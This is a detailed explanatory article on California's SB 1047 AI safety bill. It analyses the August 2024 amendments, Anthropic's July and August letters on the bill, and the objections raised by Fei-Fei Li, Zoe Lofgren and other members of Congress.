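# SB 1047 in August 2024: the amendments, Anthropic's letter, Musk's endorsement and the Assembly vote

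## What was SB 1047, and what did the August 2024 amendments change?

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February. Its sponsors (in California, the outside groups that promote a bill) were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener rewrote many of its enforcement provisions in August. The Legislature passed it late that month, and the governor vetoed it in September.

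The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the final (enrolled) text sent to the governor, defines a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power. Fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) could produce another covered model if the fine-tuning passed separate, lower thresholds. According to a June staff analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the main threshold was roughly ten times the compute used to train any model then in existence.

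SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage caused by cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or by a model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

Before training, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), a plan for managing the risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to assess the model and put safeguards in place, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer also had to undergo audits, submit a signed compliance report each year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

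The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32–1 on 21 May. Two Assembly committees then approved it, by 8–0 in June and 9–1 on 2 July.

### The sequence in August

On 7 August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills that cost the state money. The committee voted 11–3 to release it on 15 August, and Wiener announced his amendments the same day. The amended text appeared on 19 August, and the Assembly amended the bill again on the floor on 22 August. These dates come from the legislative log in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

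Some differences between the June analysis, which includes most of the earlier bill's text, and the enrolled bill may predate August. The Assembly amended the bill again on 3 July, and Wiener had promised to restructure the enforcement provisions with the Judiciary Committee. The best guide to the August changes is *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which goes through the amendments provision by provision. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was on the sponsors' side as senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so he had an interest in how the changes looked. The enrolled bill matches his account on most points.

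### Where the regulator's work went

The most visible change removed the Frontier Model Division (FMD), a state regulator that the earlier text would have created inside the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). Calvin wrote that the FMD's three most important responsibilities had moved to GovOps itself. That is accurate, but the FMD would have had about a dozen duties.

| Duty of the FMD in the June text | In the enrolled bill |
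|---|---|
| Receive protocols, compliance certifications and incident reports | Attorney General |
| Update the compute thresholds for covered models from 2027 | GovOps, with the board's approval |
| Issue guidance on preventing unreasonable risks | GovOps, with the board's approval |
| Accredit third-party auditors | No accreditation; GovOps writes binding audit rules, with the board's approval |
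| Review certifications every year and publish a summary | No successor |
| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | No successor |
| Publish anonymized reports of safety incidents | No successor |
| Describe AI events that could amount to a state of emergency | No successor |
| Run an advisory committee on open-source AI | No successor, though the board keeps an open-source seat |
| Charge developers fees to cover its costs | No successor |
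| Draft model jury instructions | No successor, but their content survives in the list of "reasonable care" factors |

The board in the table is the Board of Frontier Models, which the June text had put in charge of the FMD. The August amendments enlarged it from five members to nine, adding expertise in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Under the enrolled bill, GovOps would draft the regulations and guidance, which would take effect only after the board approved them. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* pointed out at the time that the guidance would not have bound anyone, because developers only had to "consider" it.

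Wiener defended the removal in his press release by saying that enforcement had always run through the Attorney General's office. That is true of the power to sue, which the FMD never had. But the Attorney General lost a specialist staff whose job included reading every certification and flagging likely violations. The enrolled bill sends the Attorney General the paperwork but doesn't require anyone to review it each year.

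### Perjury

In the June text, a company's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify compliance every year, and within 30 days of a model's first release, under penalty of perjury. Opponents emphasized this penalty. The California Chamber of Commerce warned of "potential criminal liability", and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* describes a more extreme claim, that the FMD would have had "police powers" to jail model developers. Perjury in California requires a willful statement of something the speaker knows to be false, so an honest mistake about a model's safety would not have qualified. Still, companies understandably disliked the clause, because a named officer could have faced prison over a document full of judgment calls.

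Under the August amendments, the same officer signs a "statement of compliance", which goes to the Attorney General with no mention of perjury. Two accounts from the bill's supporters differ on what replaced perjury. According to Wiener's press release, civil penalties replaced the criminal ones, while Calvin wrote that the statements "conform with existing law on the submission of false documents to a public agency".

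The enrolled bill supports Calvin. Section 22606 lists everything the Attorney General could recover in court, and the list includes no civil penalty for a false statement of compliance. The bill's general civil penalty applies only where a violation causes harm or creates an imminent risk. Another section forbids false or misleading statements about a developer's SSP, but only where they already break some other state law, and its own penalty covers only conduct that would violate the Labor Code. An officer who signed a false statement that caused no harm or imminent risk would have faced no fine under SB 1047 itself, so any deterrent would have come from existing laws.

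### From "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care"

The June text required an SSP that "provides reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The drafters specified that reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty, but they did not explain what it did mean. The enrolled bill requires protections that would satisfy a duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing such a model, if the developer carried them out successfully.

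Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law, the care a reasonable person would have taken in the situation. The change from "reasonable assurance" to reasonable care shifted the focus from the result to the developer's conduct. Under the older wording, a developer whose model turned out dangerous would have had some trouble arguing that its assurance had been reasonable. Brookings judged that reasonable assurance was probably the more demanding standard but had far less precedent behind it, and that the exchange meant "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment". That seems right, though reasonable assurance was so new in this setting that nobody can say how much rigor a California court would have required.

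To fill out the standard, the enrolled bill names four considerations for a court, all "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of the developer's SSP;
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it;
- whether the SSP, in quality and implementation, was inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- the quality and rigor of the developer's work in investigating, documenting, evaluating and managing the risk of critical harm.

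The June text had already directed the FMD to draft model jury instructions around five very similar considerations, which the courts could adopt or ignore. The August amendments moved the substance of those considerations into the statute. Under the third factor, a developer's legal position depends partly on what its competitors do. A thin protocol would compare well if every large laboratory wrote one, but it would look worse in court if one of them raised its standard.

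Wiener's press release mentioned one more element, whether a developer had consulted the standards of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This is not one of the four factors, but a separate provision requires developers to consider NIST guidance.

The enrolled bill also softened the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, which in both texts applies however careful the developer has been. In the June text, the risk was that the model "can cause or enable" a critical harm. In the enrolled bill, it must be that the model "will cause or materially enable" one. Calvin explained "materially" with the example of a bad actor who alters a safe model to make it dangerous. If that person could have built the dangerous model just as easily from scratch, the original developer has not materially enabled the harm.

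### What the Attorney General could do before any harm

Pre-harm enforcement means legal action by the state against a developer before anything has gone wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024) reported that Anthropic, in a July letter to Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, had proposed that the bill focus instead on holding companies responsible for causing catastrophes. Wiener said his amendment narrowed pre-harm enforcement but did not eliminate it.

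The change loosened one remedy while tightening another. According to the committee staff's summary of the June text, the Attorney General could obtain court orders, damages, a full shutdown or the deletion of a model only in response to harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The staff attached no such condition to the civil penalty, which could reach 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one.

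In the enrolled bill, the opposite is true. The civil penalty is available only if the violation causes death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Injunctive relief, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is listed alongside the penalty without conditions.

In practice, courts would have limited injunctions to wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin noted that California law already sets this limit, so the bar is "high but reachable when truly necessary". The amendments also removed shutdown and deletion from the bill's list of remedies, but a court could still have ordered them under its power to grant any other relief it thought appropriate.

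Suppose a developer has spent more than $100 million on the computing power to train a model. The tests in its safety protocol are vague, and the protocol doesn't make clear when the company would shut the model down. The developer has released the model anyway, but no one has been harmed and no danger is imminent.

Under the June text, the Attorney General could have sued immediately for a civil penalty. The maximum penalty would have been $10 million if compute were the developer's only cost apart from labor, or $12 million if the developer had also spent $20 million on data. The court could not have ordered the developer to repair the protocol.

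Under the enrolled bill, the developer would face no penalty on these facts. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted protocol and ask a court to declare the developer in breach and award attorney's fees. The court could in theory also issue an injunction requiring a better protocol, but the state would have to show a threat of irreparable injury, and there is little sign of one on the facts assumed here.

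Now suppose that the poor protocol leads to harm. The enrolled bill calculates the penalty on compute alone, at average market prices for cloud computing at the time of training:

- first violation: 10% × $100 million = a ceiling of $10 million;
- any subsequent violation: 30% × $100 million = a ceiling of $30 million.

A single injury caused by the violation would be enough, because the harm need not be a critical harm. If a catastrophe did $500 million of damage, the penalty ceilings would be only 2 percent and 6 percent of the loss. The larger exposure would be to damages, including punitive damages, which the bill does not cap.

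So after a disaster, the civil penalty would have been a minor part of what a developer owed. It was mainly useful to the state before one, when there are no losses to compensate and only a fine can make a developer pay for a bad protocol. The August amendments removed that use, except where the state could prove an imminent risk. Some observers told the newspaper that the amendments weakened the bill, and they were right about this provision. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter critical of the bill, conceded in *SB 1047 is Amended* that if AI really posed the dangers supporters feared, the amended bill would be among the "lightest touch ways" of dealing with them, though it disputed that premise.

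### The $10 million threshold for fine-tuning

Under the June text, anyone who used at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. The text set no minimum cost for the fine-tuning, and it would have let the FMD change the operations threshold from 2027. Companies that build on open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, had reason to worry about where the FMD would set it.

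The August amendments added a second test, which required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million in compute. GovOps could adjust the number of operations, but only the Legislature could change the dollar figure, apart from a yearly inflation adjustment. A startup that spent $9 million fine-tuning an open model would have had no duties as a developer, whatever number of operations GovOps set. Calvin added that a company would count only its own fine-tuning, not what others had already done to the model.

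Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that the amendments seemed "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and open-source communities. This is too harsh about fine-tuning, since the new threshold excluded nearly everyone who modifies open models from the bill. The criticism is fairer with regard to the original developers of open models, who still had to take care over what others might do with derivatives of their models.

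The extent of that responsibility is not entirely clear because the enrolled bill seems to contain a drafting slip. In the June version, a "covered model derivative" included any copy that someone had fine-tuned below the compute threshold. The enrolled definition keeps that clause but adds that the fine-tuning must cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy with $1 million of fine-tuning is neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the original developer's duties over derivatives do not extend to it.

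It is hard to believe anyone intended this. The committee staff had warned in June that small amounts of fine-tuning matter a great deal. They noted that, by OpenAI's account, a model's behavior begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Leaked figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. Fine-tuning on so little data is thus an obvious way to strip out a model's safeguards. A court might have applied the bill as intended despite the mistake, since the bill required courts to construe it liberally, but a developer's lawyers would certainly have pointed to the wording.

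### Published protocols and stricter rules for auditors

The amendments also made some requirements stricter. Under the earlier text, a developer sent its full SSP to the FMD, and the public had no right to see it. The enrolled bill required the developer to publish the SSP "conspicuously" and send the Attorney General the same redacted copy, with an update within 30 days of any material change. Redactions had to be reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or information already confidential by law. The Attorney General could see the full version on request.

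This exchange would have helped researchers, journalists and rival companies, who could have compared protocols. A court would have needed the same comparison to apply the third reasonable-care factor. The state would have been slightly worse off, because it would have received the redacted copy by default and had to ask for the rest.

The amendments also gave developers more time to specify their tests. The June text required developers to identify specific tests in the SSP before training began. Calvin said this was dropped because testing is iterative and a developer may not know in advance which tests a model will need. The enrolled bill requires a testing procedure before training and, before release, a record of the actual tests and results detailed enough for a third party to replicate them.

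The auditing rules changed more. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an FMD-accredited auditor before using or releasing a model. The enrolled bill instead required an independent audit every year from 1 January 2026, with a published report. GovOps would have had until 1 January 2027 to issue its binding audit rules, so auditors in the first year could have had only "best practices" to follow.

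Calvin reported that the Attorney General could now seek civil penalties against auditors who knowingly make material misrepresentations. The enrolled bill's penalty clause singles out violations of paragraph (6) of the auditing provisions, which concerns the publication of reports, but the ban on misrepresentation is in paragraph (7). Someone probably renumbered the paragraphs and missed the cross-reference. The mismatch would have made little difference, because the same clause also covers auditors who intentionally or recklessly violate the other auditing provisions. Penalties for related violations could total $10 million.

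### The floor amendments of 22 August

FastDemocracy's log records that the Assembly amended the bill on 22 August but does not describe the changes. These last amendments did not undo the August package, since every major item in Calvin's overview is in the enrolled bill, but their content is otherwise uncertain.

Several changes between the June text and the enrolled bill do not appear in Calvin's overview, and each could date from 3 July, 19 August or 22 August. Audits start earlier, and penalties are calculated from compute cost alone. The definition of critical harm is narrower for cyberattacks, since the model must now conduct the attack or provide "precise instructions" for it. For harm by a model acting on its own, the June text required conduct amounting to a serious or violent felony. The enrolled bill covers any Penal Code crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence,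 provided the model acted with limited human oversight.

The amendments did not change the organized opposition's position. On 23 August, the day after the last amendments, a business coalition sent Assembly members the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), which urged a "no" vote, arguing that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill.

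## How did Anthropic come to say that the benefits likely outweighed the costs?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude AI models, declined to support SB 1047 in July 2024 but listed the changes that would gain its support. A month later, after Wiener had made some of them, Anthropic's chief executive told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

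Anthropic listed its proposed changes in a letter of 23 July to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Axios' *Anthropic weighs in on California AI bill* (2024) broke the news two days later. Under the heading "Support if Amended", Anthropic (2024) promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes. If the Legislature made only some of them, Anthropic "may or may not" support it.

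### The argument for deterrence

Anthropic accepted the bill's premise. It expected AI systems to become capable of catastrophic harm in the near future, and it did not believe private companies had adequate incentives to manage the risk. It also liked the idea of a safety and security protocol (SSP), which resembled its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that calls for stricter safeguards as models become more dangerous. But it objected to the state judging an SSP's contents before anything had gone wrong.

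Anthropic's reason was that nobody yet knew what a good protocol looked like. Its leaders had spent months drafting their own policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic doubted that a new agency with no experience building frontier models would do better. It saw a "substantial risk" that the bill and the agencies would be wrong about what prevents catastrophes, and that developers would end up following useless rules.

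Under Anthropic's alternative, anyone developing a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety and security protocol (SSP) but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state would mostly check that the company had published its SSP and was telling the truth about following it. If a weak SSP materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

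Courts do not hold the makers of most tools liable for misuse. If a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, the manufacturer is not liable, because it has no realistic way to prevent this. Anthropic argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to avoid destructive behavior, and that they therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. In this view, companies that doubted the risk could skip the precautions "at their own peril".

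The trouble is that a company's peril is limited to what it owns. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, a point-by-point analysis on the forum LessWrong, imagined a developer worth $5 billion. It could pay for a $1 billion disaster, so liability would give it the right incentive, but it could cover only 1.25 percent of a $400 billion one. Suppose some precaution would reduce the probability of the larger disaster by one percentage point:

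- expected benefit to society: 1% × $400 billion = $4 billion;
- expected saving to the developer: 1% × $5 billion = $50 million.

A developer that cared only about money would not spend more than $50 million on this precaution. One commenter pointed out that nuclear plants pay penalties for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance, which could work if insurers charged careless developers more. Anthropic did not address the problem in July. This is a serious gap, because the disasters it was most worried about are the ones a developer would be least able to pay for.

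### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Wiener announced his amendments 23 days after the letter. The table sets Anthropic's main requests against the enrolled bill from the California Legislature.

| Request of 23 July | Enrolled bill | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the FMD | No FMD; GovOps does part of its work | Granted |
| Remove references to perjury | None remain | Granted |
| Remove the uniform pricing rule for computing power and AI models | No such rule | Granted |
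| Make the quality of the SSP a factor in reasonable care | One of four factors | Granted |
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented SSPs, false statements about them, and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines on developers generally require harm or imminent risk; injunctions are available for any violation | Partly granted |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | Still covered, but the internal reporting channel is only for contractors' staff who work on covered models | Partly granted |
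| Count a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10% of the original's cost, whichever is greater | Above $10 million, plus a compute threshold | Partly granted |
| Remove the customer-identification rule for cloud providers | Kept | Refused |
| Allow 15 days to report safety incidents | 72 hours | Refused |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Kept | Refused |

Anthropic's fine-tuning request was bigger than it looks, because a covered model trained from scratch costs more than $100 million by definition, so 10 percent of its cost always exceeds $10 million. If the original model had cost $1 billion, another company could have spent up to $100 million fine-tuning it under Anthropic's version without taking on a developer's duties.

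The enrolled bill still allowed injunctions over inadequate SSPs before any harm occurred, which Anthropic had not wanted. But it restricted fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act against a company that published no SSP or lied about it, though it did not specify a remedy. The bill generally ruled out fines even for those violations unless they led to harm or an imminent risk.

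The whistleblower rules stayed much broader than Anthropic wanted. It had asked the Legislature to protect only reports about false statements or breaches of an SSP, because it feared spurious complaints would leak trade secrets. The enrolled bill also protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that any AI model poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the employer has broken no law. This seems better than the rule Anthropic proposed. As the LessWrong analysis noted, it is odd for a company to want the power to stop employees from telling the Attorney General about such a risk.

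Anthropic said it wanted to drop the customer-identification rule because it duplicated federal requirements. The LessWrong author agreed, provided those requirements did not rest on an executive order that the next president could repeal. Anthropic may also have had a commercial interest in dropping the rule. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) noted that Amazon and Alphabet backed the company, and both sell cloud computing.

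### Amodei's letter to the governor

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom on 21 August, one day before the final floor amendments. In this second letter, Anthropic (2024) described the bill as "halfway" between the original and its own proposal. Anthropic now expected that companies like itself could manage the compliance burden, and it had far fewer concerns about the bill's effect on innovation.

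Amodei saw three main benefits. One was that every large developer would have to adopt an SSP and be honest about it. Some companies still had no such policy, others had been vague, and in his view nothing prevented them from misleading the public. He thought the requirement would be a major improvement with very little downside.

Amodei was right that publication was valuable, but the bill did less for honesty than his description suggests, because its ban on false statements was narrow. If there was no harm or imminent risk, the state's main tool against a dishonest developer would usually have been an injunction, and Amodei was uneasy about injunctions.

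He also valued the bill's deterrent effect. Tying liability to the quality of an SSP would encourage developers to write effective ones and make clear that they could share responsibility for foreseeable misuse by others. This was the core of the July proposal, and Anthropic got most of it.

The remaining benefit was to the science of reducing AI risk. Anthropic had argued against detailed rules because that science was immature. Amodei now added that its immaturity was also a reason to push companies to invest in the research, which they would have to do if courts would examine their SSPs after a disaster.

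Amodei's largest remaining worry was audits. Auditors would check whether a developer had met all of its duties, including the duty to take reasonable care. Developers could ignore the auditors' recommendations, but GovOps's binding audit rules might in practice determine what an SSP had to contain. An auditor's finding of noncompliance could also help the Attorney General get an injunction. Amodei's "best understanding" was that this would not lead to unnecessary enforcement before any harm had occurred, but he found the wording ambiguous.

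He called the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions "a vector for overreach", but conceded that it was substantially narrower than the earlier enforcement powers. The need to show a threat of irreparable injury would have narrowed it further. He also listed the cloud, incident-reporting and whistleblower rules as unresolved, but thought the burdens would be manageable if the state implemented the law judiciously.

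### The forecast of one to three years

Amodei told Newsom that serious misuse of AI could become possible "in as little as 1-3 years", citing Anthropic's work with experts in biodefense and cybersecurity. He would have preferred federal regulation but did not expect Congress to act in time. He also thought detailed rules like those for aircraft and cars might start to make sense in two or three years, once the industry had established best practices.

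These forecasts are in tension, because serious misuse could arrive before the detailed rules did. A commenter on the LessWrong analysis had made a similar objection to the July letter, arguing that if very powerful AI is only a few years away, governments need to start building their agencies immediately, because agencies take years to set up. The amended bill answered this fairly well. GovOps's first regulations were due by 1 January 2027, a little over two years after Amodei wrote, so the state would have had time to hire people and learn from the published SSPs.

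### Amodei's criticism of the bill's supporters

Amodei also blamed the bill's proponents for some of the opposition to it. He argued that burdensome or illogical rules could give all regulation of catastrophic risk a bad name, and that proponents had "underrated this issue until very late in the process".

The uniform pricing rule is good evidence for this. It had little to do with catastrophes, and the LessWrong author suspected it was there to please Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors. The rule also appeared to force anyone running a large computing cluster to sell access to it. *SB 1047 Our Side Of The Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post that draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, reports that someone made a deal to combine that sponsor's wish list with the safety provisions. The wish-list item it names is CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster,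 which remained in the enrolled bill.

But further fixes to the bill would probably not have satisfied the organized opposition, since the business coalition still urged a "no" vote after amendments had removed the pricing rule, the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause.

### How far was it an endorsement?

Amodei's letter assessed the bill favorably but did not endorse it. He wrote that the benefits "likely" outweighed the costs, added "we are not certain of this", and never asked Newsom to sign the bill. The July letter had stated Anthropic's position in its subject line, but the August one gave only the bill's number and author. Anthropic had promised support only if it got every amendment it requested, so it was free to withhold an endorsement.

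Campus Technology called the letter "cautious support", which is about right. Astral Codex Ten is more generous, saying that Anthropic "dithered" and then came out in support once Wiener had taken its feedback into account. The letter still helped supporters, because one of the few companies certain to fall under the bill had said it could accept the requirements, though it would have helped more if Amodei had asked for the bill to be signed.

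### Did Anthropic weaken the bill?

Anthropic clearly influenced the August amendments. Wiener told Zeff (2024), in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*, that he believed they addressed the "core concerns expressed by Anthropic and many others in the industry". *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, from the Center for AI Safety, whose Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, describes the amendments as a response to "various stakeholders, including Anthropic". It is harder to say how much of the credit or blame belongs to Anthropic alone, because other critics had attacked the perjury clause, for instance, and Wiener had already promised to restructure enforcement.

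Critics objected most to the change in pre-harm enforcement. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, reported that the amendments had loosened legal liability on Anthropic's recommendation, since the Attorney General could no longer sue for negligence before a catastrophe. It still thought the bill's framework was intact. Before the amendments, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, had told Vox that Anthropic's proposal was like banning the Food and Drug Administration from requiring clinical trials. The comparison goes too far, because Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act against missing SSPs, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks.

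The LessWrong author made the complaint more carefully, arguing that lawsuits over an inadequate safety and security protocol were the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe, and that some catastrophes would leave nobody able to seek damages. The author was unsure whether the original bill was good on balance and recognized that the power to sue could impose unjustified costs, but still thought Anthropic's requests did not look like those of a company greatly concerned about existential risk.

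In both letters, Anthropic replied that the state did not yet know enough to write good rules. In July it warned that setting detailed rules too early could lock the industry into poor practices, and argued that a narrower bill would attract broader support. In August Amodei acknowledged that transparency alone was not enough, because companies could publish very weak plans and face little more than public disapproval. He also wanted "harder incentives", and suggested liability, private regulators or insurance rules.

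This is a good argument against letting an agency dictate the details of every SSP, but a much weaker one against fining a developer whose SSP is plainly inadequate. A court can see that a company has barely tested for bioweapons risk without knowing the best way to test for it. The critics were therefore right that the bill lost something valuable when those fines were removed. Anthropic had asked for most of that change, and it stood to gain as one of the companies that could have been fined.

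### The endorsement of SB 53

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic's public account of the bill grew less favorable. *The case for targeted regulation*, which Anthropic published in autumn 2024, said the company had been "positive about it overall" but that the bill was imperfect and had failed to win over a critical mass of stakeholders.

On 8 September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, Wiener's next AI safety bill, which relied mainly on disclosure. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reported that Anthropic was the first large AI company to back the bill. In its announcement, Anthropic (2025) contrasted SB 53 with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Amodei told KQED that the company had had "mixed feelings" about SB 1047 because complying with "all these precise tests" would have been too rigid.

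That poorly describes the bill Amodei assessed in August 2024. The August amendments had dropped the requirement to name specific tests before training, and Amodei had praised the bill in his letter for letting companies decide the details of their safety and security protocols. His remaining concerns about the bill being prescriptive were about audits and injunctions.

SB 53 was closer to what Anthropic had wanted in July 2024. It gave companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents, the period Anthropic had requested in place of 72 hours. But Anthropic's list of what SB 53 would achieve did not include liability for catastrophes, which the company had called the core of its proposal in 2024. Developers would face penalties for breaking the commitments in their safety frameworks, so they still had some incentive to commit to very little, as Amodei had warned Newsom a year earlier.

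## Why did Pelosi, Fei-Fei Li and OpenAI oppose the bill?

The bill's best-known opponents had different objections, and some were responding to an earlier version. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, criticized the bill before the August amendments, mainly for its effects on open-source models and universities. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, backed eight California Democrats in Congress who thought the science was too immature for such a law. After the amended text appeared, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote that the federal government, not the states, should regulate frontier models.

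### Fei-Fei Li's article

Li (2024) argued that the bill would most harm the public sector, universities and "little tech", which were already at a disadvantage to the largest companies. Fortune published her article, *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…*, on 6 August, nine days before Wiener announced his amendments.

One of Li's complaints was that if somebody misused a model, the bill would hold the original developer liable as well as the culprit. She wrote that no developer could predict every use, least of all "budding coders and entrepreneurs". But neither version of the bill would have applied to budding coders, because they could not afford to train or fine-tune a model on the scale it covered. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, replied in an open letter that the bill required developers only to take reasonable precautions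 against a few extreme harms, not to predict every use.

Li's argument was stronger for companies such as Meta, which let anyone download their large models. Both versions of the bill held the original developer partly responsible for what others did with its model. The August amendments narrowed this to harms the developer had caused or materially enabled, but someone who thinks developers should never be held responsible for misuse by others would still have objected.

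Li's criticism of the shutdown requirement, or "kill switch", was largely out of date. She feared that programmers would not build on a model that its developer could delete. That fear had some basis in the spring, when the bill's exemption for certain licensed copies was hard to follow. The California State Assembly's June analysis called the requirement "a source of constant consternation" for open-source developers, and an Assembly committee rewrote it to exclude derivatives that the developer did not control.

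The June text counted an unmodified copy of a model as a derivative, so a copy on somebody else's computer was probably already exempt from the shutdown requirement when Li wrote. But the definition of a full shutdown also listed "a covered model" without mentioning control, which left some doubt. The California Legislature's enrolled text removed that doubt by adding "controlled by a developer". Calvin's overview does not list this change, so it may date from July.

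Li would have had a stronger argument if she had cited the bill's rules for large computing clusters. The bill required cluster operators to be able to shut down the resources of any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, even if the customer was only running models. A cloud provider could therefore have been able to cut off a big start-up building on an open model, although the bill did not say when the provider should do so.

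Li also predicted a "death knell" for academic AI. Students and researchers need open models to study, and she expected companies to release fewer of them. She conceded that academic models fell below the bill's thresholds, but thought more public investment could push them over. Even then, a public university would probably have been exempt, because only a "person" could be a developer and the bill's definition of that term covered nongovernmental bodies. A private university such as Stanford could have come under the bill if it spent more than $100 million on computing power for a single model.

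Li had a start-up, World Labs, as well as an academic post. Fortune (2024) reported in September that the company had raised $230 million. It would have had to spend more than 40 percent of that on computing power to train one covered model, so the bill was unlikely to apply to it directly soon.

### Lofgren's letter and Wiener's reply

Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, also before the amendments. She asked the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She argued that AI safety was still a new science and that there were no standardized tests for whether a model could cause a critical harm. She added that the bill required companies to follow guidance from industry and NIST that did not yet exist.

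Wiener answered on 11 August in a letter on the campaign site SafeSecureAI (2024). He pointed out that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on the misuse of foundation models (large, general-purpose models). He also said that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. Lofgren was right that NIST had no final guidance, but the enrolled bill required developers only to "consider" such guidance.

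The argument that the science was immature was stronger against the June text than against the amended one. Anthropic had started from the same premise and concluded that developers should write their own protocols and be held responsible for the results, and the August amendments moved the bill in that direction. Reasonable care also depends on what people know at the time, so a court would not normally blame a company for failing to run a test that nobody had invented.

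Lofgren's other main objection was that the bill focused on hypothetical catastrophes and neglected demonstrable harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Li had said much the same. Wiener replied that California usually passes separate bills on separate problems, and he listed nine other bills then before the Legislature, several of them on deepfakes. This was a good answer, because a law against one danger does not have to cover the rest.

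Lofgren and Wiener also disagreed about the evidence for catastrophic risk. Lofgren saw little scientific evidence that advanced models had led to mass casualties or weapons. Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who expected advanced models to be able to create new pathogens soon, and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified such weapons as a potential threat from their models. Both could be right, since Lofgren was mostly describing what had happened so far and Wiener what experts expected, but a law meant to prevent the first disaster shouldn't require evidence that one has already happened.

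On open-source models, Lofgren made the same arguments as Li about liability and the kill switch, and cited a recent federal report that advised the government to monitor open models for now rather than restrict them. Wiener said she had misread the shutdown provision, which applied only to models in the developer's possession.

Lofgren also warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or withhold models from California, as Meta had recently withheld a model from the European Union. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any company doing business in the state, wherever it was located. The enrolled bill's definition of a developer does not mention location. On this reading, a company would have had to leave the California market entirely to escape the bill. Moving to Texas, or withholding one model from Californians while selling them others, would not have been enough.

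### The letter to Newsom and Pelosi's statement

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill if it reached him. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reported that they admitted it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on state legislation. They wrote before the Appropriations Committee voted that day, so their letter addressed the bill as it stood before the amendments.

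Most of the members' letter repeated Lofgren's arguments. The members also thought it unreasonable to expect developers "to completely control what end users do", and said developers could not easily certify certain outcomes without undermining users' privacy. Neither version of the bill required complete control. The objection about certification was stronger against the June text, which had a perjury clause and a "reasonable assurance" standard, but Wiener announced on the day the members wrote that both would be removed.

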